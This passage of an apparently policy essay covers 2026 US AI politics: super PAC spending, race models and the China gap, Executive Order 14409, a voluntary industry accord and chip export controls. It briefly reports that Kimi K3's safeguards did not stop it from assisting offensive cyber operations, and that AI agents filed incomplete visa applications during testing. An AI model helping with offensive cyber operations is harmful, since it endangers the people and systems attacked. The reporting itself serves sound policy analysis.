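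Leading the Future also lost some support because of the attack. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still plans to spend in 2028, but legislators will fear its threats less if they doubt that donors will fund them.

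Other legislators who wrote AI bills did well in 2026. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First, and Rutinel had made his work on AI central to his campaign. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, months after the White House had opposed Fiefia's frontier AI bill. These results give state legislators little reason to think that writing an AI law ends a career. But journalists have reported no multimillion-dollar campaign against any of the three, so while their victories show that the subject is safe with voters, they don't show that a candidate can easily survive an attack like the one on Bores.

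### Looking for a changed vote or clause

The reporting on the midterms identifies no legislator who changed a vote or a clause on frontier AI because of super PAC money. Two episodes come closest to showing such a change.

In late 2025, shortly after the first advertisements against Bores appeared, Governor Kathy Hochul was reported to be considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. She and lawmakers agreed on a weaker version that December. The timing is consistent with the election spending having deterred her, since a governor facing re-election might well notice a new $100 million fund. But the advertisements attacked Bores rather than Hochul, and Think Big had spent only $118,350 on them at that point. Companies were also lobbying against the bill in the usual ways, which could have produced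 the same result without any election spending.

In the other episode, a clause became less favorable to industry after the election. Section 9 of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier AI safety, would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan released a new summary under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change and notes that the full text had not yet appeared.

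The new clause is a defeat for Leading the Future, which wanted the opposite. It is unclear whether Public First's money helped produce it, because Trahan had been moving in this direction before anyone voted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which met objections in June. When Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, introduced the bill in July, they said that seven weeks of feedback had led them to narrow its effect on state law, according to Capitol Releases.

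The House majority changed in November, which made Obernolte's agreement less necessary, and he had not signed on to the new version by December 1. The election may therefore have changed the clause by changing which party controlled the House. AI money did not give the Democrats that control, since they led by 86 seats and only ten candidates backed by Public First won, at least one of them a Republican.

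The candidates' own statements are no better as evidence of influence. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness after the election, but he may already have held that view. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, had already introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks. In both cases the donors seem to have backed candidates who already agreed with them, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation despite the $2 million spent on him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, called for federal guardrails.

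A better test would compare legislators who received this support with similar ones who did not, using each legislator's earlier statements about AI as a baseline. Even that test would miss bills that legislators never introduced because they feared an attack.

Leading the Future may also need less from Congress than its opponents do, because it only has to block a strict law. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election. With 56 seats, Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach 60, and the president could still veto the bill. In September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Few of those races decided who would control the Senate, but the winners' votes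 could help decide whether a federal AI law reaches 60.

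## The argument from competition with China

The American version of the competitiveness argument is that a safety rule slows American developers, the delay lets Chinese developers take the lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk the rule reduces. President Trump relied on this argument when he called off the signing of the May order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order*. Some people who want AI development to slow down also accept part of it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

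### Two countries deciding whether to race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in order to argue against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. People who favor a race assume that developers can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, so national security depends on who gets it first. They also assume that the rival is racing or soon will be. The table adapts the paper's payoffs to the United States and China, with the American payoff first. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

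| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the US either way, and the same is true for China, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

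The table leaves out the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe for both countries. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −C to each country. If two equally matched countries both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone almost certainly wins, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint if a country considers the catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

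Even then, each country has to trust the other to hold back. If the rival races, holding back is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, where C is the cost of the catastrophe. The 0.15C loss is the same either way, so racing is the better response to a racing rival no matter how large C is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a 15 percent risk, but adds to its model the size of the leader's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In this model, both countries pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe. Between these extremes, both may prefer a mutual pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. In the bleaker model of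 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe is.

Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its model compares racing with a complete pause, so it doesn't directly apply to a 30-day review.

### How a lead pays for caution

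*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has a model that fits a limited rule better because each team can choose any level of precaution. A team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

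Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the other team must set its own just below s − Δ to overtake. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the other team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the other team to overtake.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If its government requires 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. The competitiveness argument is most persuasive here, because a safety rule in one country has made both countries less safe. But a rule requiring 0.6 or less would not put the leader at a disadvantage, and a rule requiring full precautions would lower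 the chance of disaster to 30 percent, though the rival would win the race.

The leader could take full precautions and still win if its lead widened to 0.5 or if enmity fell to 0.3. Someone who thinks competition with China prevents caution therefore has reason to support export controls that widen the lead, or diplomacy that reduces enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. That is hard to arrange when governments and researchers regularly publish estimates of the capability gap.

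### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with earlier American models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap at the upper end of AISI's range for a later model, GLM-5.3.

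The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas, including software, science and mathematics. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas results on the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two. CAISI is a government body with a stake in American leadership, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

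The research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, it found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The table shows how much of each estimated lead a review would use up if it delayed American developers by its full length and didn't delay Chinese ones at all.

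| Estimate | Gap | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, two Chinese models, cyber only | 4–7 months | 14–25% | 43–75% |
| Barry, best open-weight model, cyber only | 6–7 months | 14–17% | 43–50% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 13% | 38% |
| DeepSeek's own tests, same model | 2 months | 50% | 150% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models, average | 7 months | 14% | 43% |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, average | 4 months | 25% | 75% |

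A 90-day review would be long enough to lose the lead only on DeepSeek's figures, and a 30-day review would not be long enough on any estimate in the table. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities since September 2024, which is about 1.2 points in 30 days and 3.5 in 90. Both are smaller than the average gap between open-weight and closed models, which is 8 points.

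Other estimates express the American lead as a small percentage, which can't be converted into months. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the lead at 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on one benchmark. Easy tests also hide differences. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of the best American model on three mathematics contests but 34 points behind on an unpublished software test.

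The gap also changes quickly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported that tighter chip rules and better defenses against copying might push Chinese models up to nine months behind.

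### What a review delays

The table exaggerates how much a review would set a developer back, because delaying a model's release need not delay development. While officials test a finished model, its developer can keep using it internally and train the next one. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, in January, May and September. With a 30-day review of each, it would release them in February, June and October. The public would get every model a month late, but the delay wouldn't grow, and the company's research might not slow down at all.

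Releasing American models later may also delay Chinese developers. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused them of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, The Korea Times reports. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Outsiders cannot easily distill a model before its release, so an American delay holds back both sides to the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

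A review could still slow development if it took engineers away from their research, or if officials demanded changes that required retraining. The harm to a company is also easier to see than the harm to the country. A model that stays near the top of the rankings for two months loses half that time to a 30-day delay. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that takes part could lose sales to an American competitor that doesn't. Its executives may talk about China when they are more worried about that competitor.

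There is little evidence on the cost of compliance. An insider quoted by Hindustan Times puts Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models at $2 billion over five years. That is $400 million a year, almost 27 times CAISI's annual budget of $15 million, but it is the cost of an arrangement Anthropic chose, not of obeying a law. Complying with the state laws should be much cheaper for a company that already has a safety plan.

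China also regulates AI before release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if they offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so China, too, restricts release more than research.

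These rules weaken the claim that only American companies face delays. But they mostly control content, so they don't show that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations.

### Why a small delay might still matter

A defender of the argument can accept all these numbers and still oppose the review. In the race model, a lead allows a country to be careful. If a government uses a month of its lead on a routine review, it has a month less when it discovers a dangerous model. On this view, the US should save its lead for when caution matters most.

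A one-month delay could also leave a country much further behind in capability than it would today if AI systems take over much of AI research, because progress could then speed up sharply. If research doubled in speed, a 30-day delay would lose as much progress as a 60-day delay does now. A short review could also get longer once an agency exists to run it.

These points are hard to dismiss, but the same reasoning would apply to any delay at any time. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks they keep finding new reasons to feel behind, such as China's talent or its electricity supply. But of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks enough advanced chips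 to turn the extra power into AI. Unless supporters of the argument say what lead would be enough, no evidence about the gap can count in favor of a rule.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They also point out that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. Saving a lead to use later helps only if officials can recognize a dangerous model when it arrives, and testing is partly meant to help them do that.

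### Chip exports as a test

Hindustan Times lists the fear of falling behind China among the arguments that helped gut the order Trump signed in June. But officials may cite China because it sounds better than saying they dislike regulation or want to please a company. Chip exports help separate these motives. Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, so officials worried about China would want tight export controls, while officials trying to please Nvidia and other chip makers, which want more customers, would want loose ones.

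In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to keep the chips from reaching China through other countries. Nvidia attacked the rule publicly. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce Department officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. On the same day they warned companies worldwide against using chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

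The government changed its policy twice in 2025 on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier limits. In April it began requiring a license, which halted sales. In July, days after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. The rivalry with China had hardly eased in those three months, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal. Huang's lobbying might, but it isn't the only other explanation, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, which doesn't keep the chips from Chinese developers.

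That December the administration went further and agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, this time for a 25 percent share. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that, by May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China, so the number of approved chips overstates how much the approvals helped Chinese developers.

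Congress considered tightening the rules in the 2025 defense bill. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. But Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it, and they had a commercial reason to do so because they buy huge numbers of chips.

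Huang and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argue that loose controls help America because selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology and takes revenue from Huawei. The warning about Huawei's chips fits this argument, so officials may have been concerned about China, but the test shows that they applied that concern selectively. They treated a month's wait for an American model as a threat to America's lead, but approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips that would have eased China's main shortage.

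People who use the argument also differ in how closely their positions follow from it. Huang opposes AI regulation and has lobbied to sell chips to China, which fits Nvidia's interests better than it fits a wish to protect the American lead. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible so that developers have room to slow down, in line with the race model. But Anthropic gives up little by taking this position, since it sells no chips and competes with the Chinese laboratories that need them.

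Controls tightened in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. House leaders of both parties then supported adding chip limits to the 2027 defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. As Culpepper's theory would predict, Nvidia lost influence once the public was paying attention. The president still supported the company and pressed its board to reinstate Huang after he resigned.

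According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models were three to six months behind in September and could fall up to nine months behind. If that is right, chip rules and defenses against distillation would together add at least three months to the lead. By comparison, shortening the government's access period from 90 days to 30 saved at most two months.

### China as a reason to test models

Security officials also use competition with China to justify testing. According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. This directive imposes no requirements on American developers, but it gives opponents of regulation a reason to support CAISI, which also tests American models.

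AISI's estimate of the gap is a more direct reason to test American models early. If open-weight models match a new American model's cyber abilities four months later, hackers can then use those abilities without the developer's safeguards. Defenders have four months to find and fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit, or five if they get access a month before release. That extra month matters more when China is closer behind, so a short lead can also be a reason for a review, even though it is used as an objection to one.

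### When the rival is the United States

European companies that have asked for a delay to the AI Act make a similar argument, but they usually worry about American rivals. The danger is mostly economic dependence on an ally, not military domination by an adversary, so it is harder to claim that losing the race would be worse than the risks the Act addresses. The Act also covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so OpenAI and Google have the same duties there as the French company Mistral.

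Mistral was also behind before those duties applied. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024, so Mistral was roughly eight or more months behind. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies may have spent money preparing for them, but the rules can't have created a gap of that size before then.

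## Factions in the White House and the 2026 executive order

Officials in the Trump administration spent the spring of 2026 arguing over whether the government should test frontier models before companies release them. Most had opposed AI regulation until then, but some changed their minds because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Leaked drafts and news reports show, almost day by day, how officials developed the resulting order, Executive Order 14409.

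### From the bank meeting to the canceled signing

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about the cybersecurity risks of Mythos, according to the Los Angeles Times. Around the end of the month, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which draws partly on the New York Times, reports that the options included a formal government review of all new models before they went on the market. Some officials wanted a weaker system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them.

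On May 5, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements under President Biden. Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* on May 21 that the announcement was no longer on the department's website. Its removal may mean officials disagreed about the agreements, but it doesn't show that testing stopped.

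The administration had dropped mandatory review by May 8, when Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that did not require government approval for new models. This may have been the largest weakening of the proposal, and its cause is the least documented. The three companies the White House had briefed may have objected, but some officials were already pressing for a weaker system. Mandatory review may never have reached a written draft. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* describes it as an idea the administration floated and then backed away from.

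Companies began receiving details of the voluntary scheme on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, two days before the planned signing. The draft specified 90 days, but some companies preferred about 14. On May 20, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would put off deciding what to do if a model failed its vetting.

David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar by then, but he still attended official briefings. That week, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, and staff secretary Will Scharf explained the order to him. Sacks asked for a shorter review but indicated that he could accept the order, according to Mint's summary of a Washington Post report.

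Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that he took a list of objections to Trump on Wednesday night. Trump canceled the ceremony on Thursday, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2.

### What changed in the text

Politico published the canceled draft on May 22, so anyone can compare it with the signed order in the Federal Register.

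| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Covered models | Classified benchmark of cyber abilities; the NSA director decides | Same |
| Lead agencies | Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Same |
| Commerce Department | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
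| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same words |

The other differences are small edits, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

In both texts, the 90 days end when a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many news reports wrongly described the period as a wait before public release. The public might have to wait longer while those partners use the model to strengthen their defenses. The draft set 90 days as a maximum, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would submit models "at least" 90 days ahead.

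The scheme was voluntary and the May draft's 90 days was only a maximum, so a developer could have offered 14 days without breaking any rule. The cut to 30 days matters only if companies expect officials to press them for the full period. The dispute over the number was therefore partly about how voluntary the scheme would be in practice.

Besides the shorter review, BGR lists only one notable difference between the May draft and the signed order, a change to the Commerce Department's role. The draft would have let other agencies deal directly with the head of NIST, which is part of the department, but the signed order has them go through the secretary. This has no obvious benefit for companies. It looks like the department was protecting its authority, as Allison's theory of bargaining among officials would predict. The department had reason to do so, because its testing body had announced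 agreements with companies in early May, and the order then put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge.

The clause on licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for ignoring it. So a developer could not use the clause to resist an export control, a canceled government contract or pressure from an official over the phone.

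### The arguments against the order

The Washington Post's sources said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg contacted Trump in the hours before the ceremony. They and Sacks reportedly argued that companies would feel they had to get clearance regardless of the order's wording, for fear of the consequences of going ahead without it. The clause on licensing was meant to address this worry, but it limits only what the order authorizes. A company that depends on government contracts may still be afraid to refuse a voluntary request.

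Sacks also warned that reviews could hold up small updates to existing models. White House officials replied that the order covered only frontier models and would exclude minor updates. They could not yet be sure, because the NSA had not set the threshold. A modest update that made a model much better at hacking might well cross it.

Sacks also argued that the next president could turn a light review into a harsh one. Officials answered that the order would not bind a future administration anyway, which is legally correct because any president can replace an executive order. But Sacks had a point about the practical effect, since a working classified benchmark and staff who knew how to use it would make it easier for a successor to impose strict reviews.

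Both sides cited China. Sacks thought long reviews would help China overtake the United States, while some officials thought China could use newly released American models to attack American infrastructure if there were no reviews. A longer review gives defenders more time but burdens developers more, so a cut from 90 days to 30 is a natural compromise. Officials could have reached it without help from companies.

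Sacks also told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government. The May 5 agreements, whose signatories included Musk's xAI, support that claim. But if companies already shared their models willingly, an order inviting them to do so should have added little burden. In Lawfare's view, the order was about as modest as a federal intervention could be, and its opponents objected less to coercion than to the government having any settled role.

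Both the companies and Trump's political allies were divided over the order. OpenAI reportedly supported it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed it with the White House. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon, wrote to urge him to sign it and to call for more oversight.

### Does the office explain the opinion?

Bessent fits Allison's view that officials' opinions often follow from their jobs. Hindustan Times describes him as particularly concerned that errant models could wreak havoc on the financial system, which is the risk a treasury secretary is most likely to hear about. The order also gave his department a leading role, though PPC Land (2026) reports that some critics questioned whether the Treasury was suited to evaluating AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money in its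 2027 budget to run the order's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

Security officials also fit this pattern. They would be blamed for a cyberattack that used a new American model, while companies would bear the cost of a late release. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to test a model alone. Security agencies also want to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Agencies that want early access for their own work have a reason to support a review even if they doubt it makes the public safer.

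Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was also aware of the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times. Her job explains this less well, because a chief of staff has to think about the president's donors and the stock market as well as his popularity with voters, many of whom distrust AI. Someone else in her job could easily have taken the other side.

Kratsios's position is less clear. He runs the science office, which might be expected to favor new technology over new rules. He still helped explain the order to its main critic, though that doesn't show he liked it. In September he attacked the idea of global arrangements to control AI in a speech at the United Nations, but accepted that Congress would "legislate and regulate".

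Sacks held no office when he changed Trump's mind. He is a venture capitalist, and his position suits investors in AI companies, but he also seems to believe what he says. Fortune (2026) describes him as convinced that any federal regulation would harm American innovation in a race with China that may be existential. His views on regulation were much the same before and after he left his post, so the post can't explain them, or why he tolerated the order early in the week and opposed it on Wednesday night. His influence came from Trump's willingness to take his call, as Krasner's objection to Allison would suggest.

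Two observers disagreed about how deep the divisions went. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who once advised a Democratic-led Senate committee, saw "fractures" between competing factions. Dean Ball, a lead author of Trump's AI policy road map, thought the disagreements were probably "healthy tension" in an administration that had long been wary of regulating these companies. Ball knew the people involved, but he had more reason than Booth to describe them favorably.

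### How good the evidence is

The evidence that Sacks helped delay the order is strong. Three unnamed people described his role to the Washington Post, and a senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had raised concerns about voluntary reviews becoming mandatory (Cai, 2026, *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*). These accounts may be less independent than they look, because the same person may have spoken to both outlets. Officials who had worked on the order for weeks and were surprised by its cancellation also had a reason to blame an outsider. The White House declined to comment to CNN.

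The reason Trump gave on the record, America's lead over China, resembles what Sacks reportedly told him the night before. But Trump had opposed AI regulation on similar grounds since taking office, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of Sacks's influence than it would be if the argument had been new for Trump. Tech Policy Press points out that the order's text hardly supports Trump's description of it as a possible "blocker", since companies could decline to take part. Trump may have relied on someone else's account of the order, or he may have read it and agreed with Sacks that companies would not feel free to decline.

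Some reports gave a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send junior colleagues. That could explain a postponement, and perhaps the private signing in June, but not why the review period shrank by two-thirds in the meantime.

The timing and the changed text are better evidence than anyone's account of a phone call. Sacks and some companies had asked for a shorter review before the cancellation, Trump canceled within a day of hearing the objections, and the review period was the only important provision that changed, so it is fairly likely that their pressure shortened it. But they objected more to having a review scheme at all, and the scheme survived. Cooksey of BGR thought that Sacks may have prevailed on the delay but lost the larger dispute.

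### A self-regulatory body and a voluntary accord

The next proposal for regulating frontier AI was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed a similar body for AI in April, that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, and that Bessent also wants one.

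In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a version in which independent technical experts would review models and industry would fund the work. Industry funding would help make up for CAISI's small budget, but it would also make the reviewers depend on the companies they review.

Days later the administration was considering a plan for an AI watchdog that broadly matched Hassabis's proposal, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk all praised his proposal. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the watchdog, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order went no further.

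If the largest AI companies wrote the rules for their own products, this order should have been issued, since the chiefs of four of them and the treasury secretary had backed the idea. Its failure counts against the claim that industry determines policy, though not against the claim that some companies can block it. Hindustan Times reports that opponents of regulation, among whom it counts Sacks, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, helped gut an order that Bessent and Wiles backed "this summer". This could be the June order, but that text was nearly unchanged, so it may be the self-regulatory draft instead. Either way, the report doesn't establish who persuaded Trump or his staff to stop.

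The administration instead adopted a weaker, voluntary accord, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Hindustan Times judged that it added little to what most of the firms were already doing. But the accord also notes that turning its steps into law over time may make sense. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) adds that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A court could then hold a developer to that standard even if no legislature had enacted it.

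On October 4 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (An order he had signed on the day of the accord told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The task force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Sacks is an external participant and that the findings go to Trump and Wiles. The people who disagreed in May are therefore likely to disagree again over the task force's recommendations.

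In October, Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His interest in mandatory reporting may come from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which ordinarily regulates companies by requiring them to disclose bad news.

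The accord gained some deadlines on December 3, when officials met the companies that had signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from using computer systems in unexpected ways |
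| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The accord's auditors are due a year before the Illinois law starts to require auditors. They are supposed to monitor the safety of models as well as compliance, while the Illinois audits cover only compliance. But Illinois can fine a company that refuses an audit, and the accord has no legal penalty.

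### Control without written rules

Opponents of regulation kept the federal government's written rules weak in 2026, but the government then restricted particular models far more severely than the May draft would have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials' fears about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had led to the export directive that took both models offline. PYMNTS, summarizing Politico, attributes the export controls to the White House, while the Congressional Research Service attributes them to the administration as a whole. The directive covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic itself decided to suspend access for everyone, though the government had left it little choice.

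Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners that officials had approved. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the administration every week to approve new users of their most advanced models, according to unnamed people who spoke to Hindustan Times. The newspaper calls this "a licensing regime in all but name". Sacks had predicted in May that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing regime. He was nearly right, but officials relied on export controls and private pressure, neither of which required the order he feared.

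The administration also asked that American evaluators see new models first, after which Britain's AI Security Institute lost its early access. Some critics of the May draft had worried that its 90-day review might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests, but the institute lost access without that review.

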